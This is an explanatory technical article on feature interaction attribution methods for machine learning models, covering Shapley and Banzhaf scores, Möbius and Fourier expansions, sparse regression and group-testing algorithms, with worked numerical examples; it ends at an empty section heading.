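# Finding a Model's Important Feature Interactions with Few Queries

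## Explaining a model by masking its input

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. A feature is a unit of input that an experimenter can keep or remove, such as a word in a film review, a sentence in a set of documents or a patch of an image. The standard procedure is ablation, in which the experimenter removes some features, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP turn these records into one score per feature. Interaction attribution extends the idea to combinations of features, because two sentences may together answer a question that neither answers alone, and two negative words may together express praise. Each ablation requires another run of the model, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every feature added, so testing them all quickly becomes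 impractical.

The same procedure also works on training data and on the internal parts of a model. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to both. Removing a training example means retraining the model without it. Removing an attention head, one of the many small units that pass information between word positions in a language model, means blanking out its contribution while the model runs.

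### Features, masks and the value function

Let n be the number of features. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, and S is the set of kept features. If each word is a feature, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has n = 6 and 2⁶ = 64 masks. A passage of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ masks, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts about 26 explanation methods that follow this pattern. They differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarize the measurements as scores.

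Removing a feature is difficult because most models accept only complete inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, drops words from texts and greys out patches of images. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, averages the model's prediction over the values that the missing features might have taken. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces each masked word with a placeholder token and blurs the masked cells of an image, while *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the masked text. A sentence full of placeholders may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so how fair a test any of these methods provides is an open question.

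The user also chooses how large each feature is, which determines n. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, keep n small by starting with sentences and splitting only some of them into phrases or words. Some behaviour can't be explained by which parts of the input are present, however the input is divided. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, not because of any particular patches.

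The value function f(S) is the single number taken from the model when only the features in S remain. Each evaluation of f is a query, and methods are compared by their query budget, the number of queries they use for one explanation. For a classifier, the natural choice is the logit of a class, the raw score that the model computes before turning scores into probabilities. A language model that writes an answer has no such number, and its answer may change with every mask.

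The usual solution is to hold the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the masked input. If the original answer consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_ℓ, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute

f(S) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, input masked to S), summed over t = 1, …, ℓ.

This is the average log-probability per token of the answer. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed. A two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has an average log-probability of −0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If a mask lowers both probabilities to 0.1, the average falls to −2.30 and the perplexity rises to 10. One pass over the original answer gives every token's log-probability, so the model doesn't have to generate new text.

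Methods differ in how they score the model's output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the probability p of the whole response and apply the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), because a regression line can go outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. For commercial models that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues generate a new answer for each mask and score its similarity to the original answer, for example by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

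The choice of scale matters because an interaction on one scale can vanish on another. Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 with two sentences masked, 0.01 with either one restored and 0.1 with both. On the probability scale the sentences reinforce each other, because each adds 0.009 alone but together they add 0.099. On the logarithmic scale each sentence adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. An interaction is therefore a property of the value function, and a statement that a model "combines" two sentences is incomplete without the scale.

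### One score per feature

Marginal attribution gives each feature one score and gives combinations none. Its raw material is the marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that lacks it, f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), and the methods differ mainly in how they average it. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, set out the main options side by side. The leave-one-out score uses a single context, the one in which every other feature is present. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages first within each size of S and then across the sizes, so that small, middling and large contexts count equally:

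φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)], summed over all S without i.

The Banzhaf value, from the study of voting power, weights all 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts equally. Since most subsets contain about half the features, it mostly measures a feature's effect on a half-masked input. LIME instead samples masks, gives more weight to those close to the full input, and fits a linear function of the kept features, with a cap on the number of nonzero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes per image to explain the Inception image classifier with LIME.

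The case for Shapley values rests on a theorem by Lundberg and Lee. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores sum to the model's actual output (measured from the output with nothing kept), absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows in every context. Wang and Jia give up the first property to gain stability. When the features are training examples, retraining on the same subset gives a slightly different model each time. Because of this noise, the Shapley rankings of CIFAR-10 images (a standard set of small labelled photographs) in their test had an average correlation of only about 0.04 between runs with different random seeds. They prove that, among the scores that satisfy the remaining axioms, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case error before any pair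 of clearly distinguishable examples swaps places.

None of this helps when the effect comes from a combination of features. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge film reviews. Masking "never" lowered the score from +0.98 to −0.96. "Never" and "fails" each counted as strongly negative on their own, but together they were strongly positive.

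A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a marginal score treats this interaction. Let "never" and "fails" be the only two features. The value function is 0 when neither is kept, −2 when only one is kept, and +3 when both are kept. Adding "never" when neither word is kept changes the output by −2, and adding it to "fails" changes it by +5. The Shapley value of "never" is the average of these changes, +1.5, and by symmetry "fails" also gets +1.5. With only two features, the Banzhaf values are the same. Leave-one-out measures only the second change, so it gives each word +5. A linear fit that gives more weight to masks near the full sentence, as LIME's does, gives each word a score between +1.5 and +5, depending on how heavily it weights those masks.

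So every method scores both words as positive, although each word alone makes the review more negative. The Shapley values would be the same for a model with no interaction, in which each word added 1.5. In the SPEX team's tests on the full sentence, marginal methods also assigned positive sentiment to "never" and "fails".

To measure how much a set of scores leaves out, one can treat it as a surrogate, a simple function f̂ that stands in for the model, and check its predictions. The measure in most of this literature is faithfulness:

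R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²,

where both sums run over all masks S and f̄ is the mean of f. A perfect surrogate has R² = 1, a surrogate that always predicts the mean has 0, and a worse one goes negative. Nobody can run all 2ⁿ masks for large n, so experimenters estimate the sums from random masks that they did not use for fitting: 10,000 per input in *SPEX*, and 1,000 in its successor, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*. (The 2024 paper on the Möbius transform divides by the sum of f(S)² instead, which comes to the same thing when f has mean zero.)

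For the two-word example the best linear surrogate is −1.75 plus 1.5 for each word kept.

| Words kept | f | Best linear surrogate | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1.75 | 0 |
| never | −2 | −0.25 | +1.5 |
| fails | −2 | −0.25 | +1.5 |
| never, fails | +3 | +1.25 | +3 |
| R² | | 0.27 | −0.46 |

The linear surrogate misses every value by 1.75. Its squared errors sum to 12.25 against a total variation of 16.75, which gives R² = 18/67, about 0.27. No other weights give a higher R². The surrogate's weights equal the Banzhaf values because, by a theorem in *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), the Banzhaf values are the exact solution of a linear regression over all 2ⁿ masks.

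Shapley values also solve a regression, but in Lundberg and Lee's version the fully masked and fully intact inputs have infinite weight. The surrogate must therefore match the model on those two inputs, but it can be badly wrong on partly masked ones. Here it is off by 3.5 on each single word and does worse than a constant.

Real models show the same ordering. In the SPEX experiments, Kang and colleagues fitted LIME, Banzhaf and SHAP scores to a small Llama model as it answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents. On inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, LIME and Banzhaf both reached an R² of 0.38, and SHAP reached −1.09. A surrogate that also scored every pair of sentences reached 0.63. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, classified by a different model, LIME reached 0.83 and Banzhaf 0.84, and adding pairs raised the R² to 0.96. The low SHAP figures are a somewhat unfair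 criticism, since Shapley values are designed to divide up the output for the intact input, not to predict outputs under random masks. They do show that SHAP scores cannot be used to predict what happens when half the text is removed.

Interactions thus matter more for some tasks than for others, and sometimes they barely matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica and supplied a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences drove the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, at least on the logit scale. A linear surrogate fitted with LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, predicted the model's behaviour well from just 32 queries. Searching for interactions in such an input would use queries for little gain. But the text alone doesn't show whether interactions matter, and Ribeiro and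 colleagues warned in the original LIME paper that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They advised estimating the faithfulness and showing it to the user with the explanation.

### Two ways to write the same function

Writing f as a sum with one term for each subset of the features gives every combination its own score. The sum can reproduce f exactly because f has 2ⁿ values and there are 2ⁿ subsets. Research on interactions uses two of these expansions throughout.

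The Möbius expansion uses AND terms, which switch on only if a whole set of features is kept. With I(T) for the Möbius coefficient of the set T,

f(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

and in the other direction

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) f(S), summed over all S ⊆ T.

In the example, the coefficient of the empty set is 0, and the coefficients of "never" and "fails" are −2 each. The pair's coefficient is 3 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 7. Each word lowers the review's score by 2, and having both adds 7, which gives a score of 3.

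The Fourier expansion uses parity terms. Each term is +1 if an even number of the features in T are kept and −1 if the number is odd, so it changes sign whenever a member of T goes in or out:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all T,

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S), summed over all S.

For the pair, the second formula gives (0 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 7/4. For "never" alone it gives (0 + 2 − 2 − 3)/4 = −3/4. With both words kept, the expansion gives −1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 7/4 = 3, which matches the model's output.

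| Set | f | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| never | −2 | −2 | −3/4 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | −3/4 |
| never, fails | +3 | +7 | +7/4 |

The Möbius coefficients are easier to read, but the Fourier coefficients are easier to work with, mainly because the parity terms are orthogonal. The squares of the Fourier coefficients, excluding the empty set's, add up to the variance of f over all masks. In this example they are 9/16, 9/16 and 49/16, so the two single words account for 18/67 of the variance, which is also the R² of the best linear surrogate, and the pair accounts for the other 49/67. To get a short surrogate, one can therefore keep only the largest Fourier coefficients and know exactly how much faithfulness is lost. This doesn't work for the Möbius coefficients. Dropping the pair's coefficient of 7 leaves a surrogate that predicts −4 for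 the full phrase and has an R² of about −1.9.

Noise in the outputs also affects Möbius coefficients more than Fourier coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of a set of five features is a sum of 32 outputs with alternating signs, so it accumulates the errors of all 32, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average, in which errors tend to cancel.

Because both expansions describe the same function, one can convert between them and read off the older scores. The appendix to *SPEX* derives the formulas. The Banzhaf interaction index extends the Banzhaf value to sets. For a pair, it is the joint effect of the two features beyond their separate effects, averaged over every way of keeping or masking all the other features. In Fourier terms it is a single coefficient, rescaled:

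Banzhaf interaction index of T = (−2)^|T| F(T).

The Möbius coefficient is the same joint effect measured with all the other features masked, and it draws on every larger set:

I(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ F(R), summed over all R ⊇ T.

The Shapley value of a feature uses only the sets of odd size that contain it:

φ_i = −2 · Σ F(R)/|R|, summed over all R that contain i and have odd |R|.

For "never", the last formula gives −2 × (−3/4) = 1.5, matching the direct calculation. The pair's coefficient of 7/4, the largest of the four, does not enter the formula because the pair has an even number of members. The Shapley value splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its set, so "never" receives −2 + 7/2 = 1.5. The Banzhaf value instead divides each coefficient by 2^(|T| − 1), which gives each member the same share for pairs and a smaller share for larger sets.

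Two things in the papers could mislead a reader who checks these formulas against them. A table in the appendix of *ProxySPEX* gives the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(T), which is right only for single features. For "never" and "fails" it would give −3.5 instead of +7, so two words that strongly reinforce each other would appear to conflict. *SPEX* first defines S as the set of masked features and later uses it for the set of kept ones. Switching between the two reverses the sign of every Fourier coefficient whose set contains an odd number of features.

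### How many interactions there could be

A function is sparse if only a few of its coefficients are large enough to matter. In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues base the search for interactions on the observations that relatively few interactions drive a model's output and that those few usually involve a small number of features. The first observation is a claim about sparsity, so it is incomplete until we specify which expansion the coefficients come from.

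The AND of d features, which is 1 if all d are kept and 0 otherwise, has one nonzero Möbius coefficient. To find its Fourier coefficients, let x_i be −1 if feature i is kept and +1 if it is masked. Then (1 − x_i)/2 is 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a masked one, and the AND is the product of these d factors. Multiplying out gives 2ᵈ parity terms, one for each subset of the d features, each with a coefficient of plus or minus 1/2ᵈ. For d = 5, the AND has 32 Fourier coefficients of size 1/32.

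Conversely, a parity of d features, the product of the x_i, has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 2ᵈ AND terms. Each x_i equals 1 − 2m_i, where m_i is 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a masked one, so the product expands into one term for each subset T of the features, with coefficient (−2)^|T|. For d = 5, the largest coefficient in magnitude is −32, even though the function's value is always −1 or 1.

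A model that relies on strict conjunctions ("answer only if all three documents are present") will have a sparser Möbius expansion, while one in which features flip each other's effect will have a sparser Fourier expansion. The largest interaction order is the same in both, because converting between them spreads each coefficient only over subsets of its own feature set. If no interaction involves more than five features, their numbers of nonzero coefficients differ by at most a factor of 32.

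A cap on the order also reduces the number of candidates, though it is still large. With 100 features there are 100 single features, 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, 3,921,225 sets of four and 75,287,520 sets of five. Including the empty set, there are 79,375,496 subsets of five or fewer features. With 1,000 features there are about 8.3 trillion. *ProxySPEX* gives a rough figure of 100⁵, or ten billion, for 100 features, which counts every ordering of the same five features separately.

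Each of these subsets has a coefficient that could in principle be large, and each query gives one equation, so without further assumptions we need as many queries as there are coefficients. In the study of attention heads that Butler and colleagues report in *ProxySPEX*, one query meant running an 8-billion-parameter model on 120 exam questions with some heads switched off. This took about 1.7 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 79,375,496 queries would take more than four years.

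## Fitting every interaction up to a fixed order

The most direct way to measure interactions is to cap their order at d, list every set of up to d features and give each set its own weight in a surrogate:

f̂(S) = Σ w(T), summed over all T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ d.

Each w(T) is the weight of one AND term. The user queries the model on random masks and picks the weights that minimize

Σ μ(S) · (f(S) − f̂(S))²,

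where μ(S) sets how much an error on mask S matters. With d = 1 this is the regression behind the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extended it to any d and worked out how the choice of μ determines the resulting interaction index.

### What each method weights

Faith-Banzhaf gives all 2ⁿ masks equal weight, so with enough queries no other surrogate of the same order has a higher R². Kang and colleagues show in the appendix to *SPEX* that the exact fit amounts to keeping every Fourier coefficient up to order d, dropping the rest and rewriting what remains as AND terms. The R² of this fit is therefore the share of f's variance in orders 1 to d.

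Faith-Shap weights a mask that keeps |S| of n features in proportion to 1/[C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of masks of that size. Like the Shapley regression, it gives infinite weight to the fully masked and fully intact inputs. With ten features, the masks that keep one feature or drop one get 39% of the finite weight, compared with 2% under equal weighting. Masks that keep five features get 7%, compared with 25%. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index from such a regression that satisfies the standard Shapley axioms, including the requirement that scores add up to the model's output on the intact input.

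Like the Shapley values, Faith-Shap can be badly wrong on half-masked inputs. Kang and colleagues measured an R² of −19.14 for Faith-Shap with pairs on the HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, where Faith-Banzhaf with pairs reached 0.63. Their test draws masks uniformly, which favors Faith-Banzhaf.

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) estimates the Shapley interaction index, which for a pair averages the joint effect of the two features over all contexts, giving each context size equal weight. It solves one regression per order. The first gives the Shapley values. The second fits pair scores to what the Shapley values leave unexplained, and each pair subtracts half its score from the prediction on masks that keep exactly one of its features. For "never" and "fails", the Shapley values are +1.5 each and the pair's index is +7. The prediction is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2 if the mask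 keeps only "never" and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 if it keeps both words, and both predictions match the model's output.

In the regression for order k, a mask of t features has weight 1/C(n − 2k, t − k) if t lies between k and n − k, and a very large constant weight otherwise. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this yields the exact index for pairs. For higher orders they conjecture a corrected formula, which their numerical checks supported. Because each regression starts from the residuals of the one before, errors in the low orders carry over into the higher ones. Fumagalli and colleagues also tried a single regression for all orders, which gave good estimates from few queries but doesn't converge to the index however many masks it uses.

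An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how much the weighting matters. Each of 11 people adds 1 to a team's payoff and each pair on the team lowers it by 0.1, except that a person working alone earns nothing. Fitted with d = 2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the rule that generated the payoffs. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0. A pair's joint effect is +1.9 with no one else on the team, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two to nine others. The index weights these ten values equally, so the first two offset the 0.1 loss in the other eight.

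### Computation and queries are separate costs

The amount of computation grows with the number of weights. With 100 features there are 5,051 weights for d = 2, 166,751 for d = 3 and 4,087,976 for d = 4, counting the empty set. Each query adds a row to a matrix with one column per weight. With 31,488 queries, the number Kang and colleagues used for inputs of this length, the matrix for d = 4 would take about a terabyte at eight bytes per entry. Solving the regression is more demanding still. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ordinary least squares takes roughly m · n²ᵈ operations for m queries, so doubling the number of features multiplies the work by 16 for pairs and by 64 for triples.

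Ordinary least squares needs at least one query per weight, but if only s of the weights are nonzero, far fewer queries can be enough to determine them. Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in signal processing in the mid-2000s, gives conditions under which this works.

In the version that applies here, f is exactly a weighted sum of s out of N candidate functions of the mask. The experimenter draws masks independently from a distribution under which the candidates are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1. No candidate's squared value exceeds K. Then, for some constant C, about C · K · s · log N masks are enough to recover f exactly with high probability. The recovery procedure takes, among all sets of weights that reproduce the queried outputs, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. LASSO is the variant that tolerates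 noise.

For parity terms under uniform random masks, K is 1. There are at most about nᵈ sets of up to d features, so the requirement becomes roughly s · d · log n queries. With n = 100 features, interactions of up to d = 5 features and s = 100 nonzero coefficients, that is about 2,300 queries for 79,375,496 unknown coefficients.

The figure is only a guide, because the theorem leaves C unspecified and in practice C could be several times larger than 1. Nobody knows s before querying the model. Real outputs are only approximately sparse, so the theory bounds the error but does not guarantee exact recovery. Any interaction above order d acts as noise. The theorem also does not reduce the computation, since a standard LASSO solver still has to process all N columns.

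### Parity terms or AND terms

The same theorem explains why LASSO works better over parity terms than over the AND terms in Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. Parity terms are orthogonal, so their columns are uncorrelated. AND terms overlap, because a mask that keeps three features also keeps every pair among them. Under uniform masks, the columns for a pair and a triple containing it have a correlation of 0.65. LASSO can then give part of the triple's weight to the pair, or vice versa, with little loss of fit.

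High-order AND terms are also rarely active. A random mask keeps all of five given features only 1 time in 32, so most queries give no direct evidence about that interaction. Rescaled to a mean square of 1, the AND term has K = 32. Every query carries information about every parity term, but this advantage disappears if the model relies on a five-feature AND, because that AND becomes 32 parity terms and s rises by the same factor. The overlap between AND columns is still a reason to prefer parity terms.

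In the appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues recommend solving this LASSO directly when n is not too large and the interactions are of low order. They suggest that a refined SPEX would choose between the two methods based on n and d, but they give no numerical threshold. They report that the direct LASSO typically gives more faithful surrogates than the AND-based regressions, but their results table has no row for it. Their printed formula omits the parity sign (−1)^|S ∩ T|. Without it, the surrogate would predict the same number for every mask.

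### Where enumeration stopped

The table below shows average R² from the SPEX experiments, which used between 16,128 and 31,488 queries per input for Faith-Banzhaf at the lengths listed. A dash marks a fit that Kang and colleagues did not run because it required too much computation.

| Input | Single features (Banzhaf) | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
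| 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 64–127 words | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |
| 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – |
| 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – |

For reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding pairs raised R² from 0.68 to 0.90. The fitted R² can't exceed the share of variance from single words and pairs, so interactions among three or more words accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance. SPEX reached 0.93 on these reviews. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, even the fourth-order fit left 16% of the variance unexplained. The budget there was many times the number of weights (1,941 for 15 sentences), so most of that 16% probably comes from interactions among five or more sentences.

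We can learn little about query efficiency from the short inputs, though. An input with 14 features has only 16,384 masks, fewer than the 21,504 queries each method had for it. When Kang and colleagues cut the number of queries to a sixteenth, the third- and fourth-order fits often had too few to work well. They fitted Faith-Banzhaf with ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting any to zero, so the fit could not exploit sparsity as LASSO does. The comparison therefore understates what enumeration could do with few queries.

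The dashes also depend on how much computation the experimenters were willing to use. For an input of 127 words, a fit with pairs has 8,129 weights, and its matrix for 31,488 queries takes about 2 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can easily hold. At 1,000 words, a fit with pairs has 500,501 weights and needs a matrix of roughly 170 gigabytes.

The estimator for the Shapley-Taylor index, another extension of the Shapley value to interactions, did not finish within thirty minutes even for pairs on the two question-answering tasks, HotpotQA and DROP. It did finish on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, where the model is a small classifier, so on short inputs the slow part was probably running the language model rather than the arithmetic. Where it finished, it was a poor surrogate, with an R² of 0.72 for pairs on the shortest reviews and −710.85 for triples on reviews of 16 to 31 words.

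Regression uses queries more efficiently than methods that estimate each interaction by sampling. Tsai and colleagues counted how many model runs each index needed before its pair scores came within a set error of their exact values. On 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap with a LASSO penalty needed 887 on average, the Shapley-Taylor index 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. Every query in a regression informs every weight, while the permutation sampling they used for the other two indices updates only a few scores per query. But 887 is about seven times the 121 weights in the fit, so even with the penalty, the regression needed more queries than weights. Because they compared each index with its own exact values, the test shows which index takes the fewest queries to estimate, not which describes the model best.

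### Designed masks for pairs

All of these regressions use random masks. *CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) instead constructs a set of masks so that the effects of single features cancel exactly in the estimates for pairs. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a power of two, M, that is larger than n. The budget is B = 2M queries.
2. Give each feature its own label, a nonzero string of log₂ M bits, and toss a coin to decide whether to flip that feature.
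3. For each of the M possible bit strings, mask or keep each feature according to whether its label and the string have an odd or even number of 1s in common, reversing the choice for flipped features. Query this mask and also its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first one dropped.
4. Estimate the Fourier coefficient of each feature and each pair by multiplying every output by the corresponding parity term and averaging over all B queries.

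For any three features, all eight combinations of kept and masked appear equally often. Because of this balance and the complementary masks, the average output and all odd-order effects, including those of single features, cancel out of every pair estimate, however large they are.

Some even-order effects remain. Suppose the labels of features a and b differ in exactly the same bit positions as the labels of c and e. The parity terms of the two pairs then either agree on every query or disagree on every query, so the estimate for one pair contains the coefficient of the other. The coin tosses make the sign of this error random, so it averages to zero over repeated designs. Two pairs with no feature in common collide in this way with probability 2/(B − 6). Kim and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of a pair's coefficient is at most 2/(B − 6) times the sum of the squared even-order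 coefficients that can collide with it.

With 100 features, M is 128, and 256 queries cover all 4,950 pairs, whereas ordinary least squares needs at least 5,051. Using fewer queries makes the estimates less precise. At B = 256, the error bound is 0.8% of the colliding variance, so a pair that accounts for less than that is hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging over independent random masks would give an error of about 1/B times the variance from all other effects, including single features. CUBE doubles this factor to 2/B but removes single features from the sum, so it is more accurate when single features account for more of the variance than even-order interactions do, as they did in the film reviews.

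Sparsity makes the remaining errors rare but large. In one synthetic test with 12 features and 64 queries, the target pair had a coefficient of 0.8 and a single other pair had a coefficient of 1. In theory, the estimate was exact 28 times out of 29 and otherwise off by 1, so it had the wrong sign once in 58 designs. When Kim and colleagues spread the same variance over 45 other pairs, the mean squared error stayed the same and the sign was never wrong.

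On real models, the results were mixed. Kim and colleagues explained predictions on three tabular datasets with 8, 11 and 14 features. Budgets started at 32 queries and went up to 128 for the 8-feature dataset and 1,024 for the other two. CUBE generally had lower error than the estimators that average over sampled masks. ProxySPEX, the tree-based method of Butler and colleagues, did better at several small budgets. Faith-Banzhaf with pairs had large errors at first, then improved sharply and had the lowest average error at the largest budget on all three datasets. This pattern is expected, since its regression has to determine up to 106 weights.

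Designed masks can thus reduce the number of queries needed for pairs when a regression would have too few to fit its weights. This advantage should be greatest for long inputs, but Kim and colleagues did not test the design on a language model, and they went beyond 14 features only with synthetic functions. These functions had up to 127 features, and the errors on them mostly followed the formula.

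## The sparse Möbius transform: finding interactions by group testing

Every regression described so far needs a list of candidate interactions, which becomes too long to handle on long inputs. The sparse Möbius transform avoids the list by masking groups of features at once and deducing from the outputs which AND terms contain a masked feature.

### Testing many items at once

During the Second World War, US authorities wanted to screen draftees for syphilis, but testing each man's blood separately was expensive. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing samples from many men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole pool, so only positive pools need more testing. This approach, called group testing, saves the most tests when few people are infected. If exactly one of 1,000 men is infected, pooling samples from half of the remaining candidates each time finds him in ten tests.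 To find d infected men among n, a procedure that chooses each pool after seeing earlier results needs a constant multiple of d · log(n/d) tests. Designs that fix every pool in advance need a constant multiple of d · log n tests if they may fail with a small probability.

In *Learning to Understand*, their 2024 paper on the Möbius transform, Kang and colleagues showed that masking a group of features is a group test on AND terms. If we treat the members of an interaction T as the infected men and the masked features G as the pool, the AND term of T disappears from the output exactly when the pool contains at least one of its members. Masking G therefore tests every interaction that touches G:

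f(all features) − f(all features except G) = Σ I(T), summed over all T that share a feature with G.

In the two-word example, masking "never" lowers the score from +3 to −2. The drop of 5 is the sum of the coefficients of "never" (−2) and the pair (+7).

Unlike a blood test, a query returns the sum of all the interactions that survive the mask, and each interaction has its own set of members to find. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they separate the interactions in these sums.

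### All queries in one round

Suppose a value function over four features has two AND terms, one that adds 2 when feature 1 is kept and one that adds 5 when features 2 and 3 are both kept. Kang and colleagues begin by choosing a few groups of features, here A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, and querying every combination of masked and unmasked groups. The output is 7 with nothing masked, 0 with A masked, 2 with B masked and 0 with both masked.

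A small Möbius transform over the groups then sorts the interactions into bins by which groups they touch. The interactions touching only A sum to 2 − 0 = 2, those touching only B sum to 0 − 0 = 0, and those touching both sum to 7 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 5. These four queries separate the two interactions but do not yet identify the features in each.

The algorithm finds the members by repeating the four queries with an extra set of features always masked. With feature 2 always masked, the bin for both groups falls from 5 to 0, so its interaction contains feature 2. With feature 1 always masked, the bin stays at 5, so feature 1 is not a member. If a bin holds a single interaction, each extra mask either leaves its sum unchanged or reduces it to zero, and the pattern of results identifies the members. One extra mask per feature is always enough. If no interaction has more than d members, a group-testing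 design needs only about d · log n extra masks.

Some bins will hold several interactions. If A were the only group, for example, both interactions would share a bin that sums to 7. Masking feature 1 would reduce the sum to 5, and this partial drop shows that the bin is mixed. To separate mixed bins, the algorithm uses three different groupings. Once it identifies {2, 3} in one grouping, it subtracts 5 from the bins that contain this interaction in the others. A mixed bin of 7 then becomes a clean bin of 2, which may allow further subtractions.

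The total number of queries is the number of groupings times the number of bins in each grouping times one more than the number of extra masks. For small inputs this saves little or nothing. In Kang and colleagues' example, the six-word film review reduced to its four largest coefficients, two groupings of four bins with six extra masks take 56 queries, out of 64 possible masks.

The method saves queries on large problems, and the paper proves two guarantees for this setting. If the s interactions are random subsets of the n features and s grows no faster than 2^(n/3), the algorithm recovers every coefficient exactly from O(sn) queries, meaning at most a constant multiple of s · n for large s and n. Its failure probability shrinks like 1/s. If the interactions are random subsets of at most d features, O(sd log n) queries are enough, as long as s grows no faster than a power of n and d no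 faster than about n^0.409. This query count grows at the same rate as that of compressed sensing with parity terms, but the computation grows only polynomially with n because the algorithm never lists every candidate interaction. All the queries can run in parallel.

Both guarantees are asymptotic, and their assumptions about where interactions lie are far from what one would expect in text. A random subset of 100 words contains about 50 of them. Among the nonempty subsets of up to five words, 95% have exactly five, so a random draw from these almost never yields a single word or a pair. In real sentences, interactions tend to overlap, as "never", "fails" and "never fails" do. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that random placement is the hard case in principle, because an algorithm could exploit any correlation between interactions. Their own algorithm does not exploit correlation,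 though, and can be hurt by it, because a pair and a triple that contains it share a bin whenever every group containing the third feature also contains a feature from the pair.

In simulations with 100 randomly placed coefficients and 1,000 features, the algorithm recovered the function perfectly from roughly 100,000 queries, or about s · n. Under the low-order assumption, it did not consistently reach zero error, and Kang and colleagues suggest that 1,000 features may be too few for the asymptotic theory to apply. A separate test with added noise used 500 features, 500 interactions and 1,000 extra masks. With about 500 bins in each of three groupings, this would take about 1.5 million queries.

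They also tried the method on a breast cancer classifier and two small language models, with inputs of at most 38 features. On the cancer data and the film reviews, AND terms from the sparse transform gave a much higher R², up to twice as high, than the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values. On multiple-choice questions they did little better than a sparse Faith-Banzhaf fit, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer. These comparisons use equal numbers of terms but not equal numbers of queries, and a separate regression on random masks refined the coefficients after the transform chose the terms. The results are therefore evidence that AND terms summarize these models compactly, but not that the algorithm finds those terms with few queries.

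The same experiments suggest that s may be large. For inputs of about 20 features, R² approached 1 only with a few thousand Möbius coefficients. The guarantee for random placement relies on three disjoint sets of about log₂ s features each, which limits s to roughly 2^(n/3), or about 100 when n = 20.

### Choosing each mask after seeing the last output

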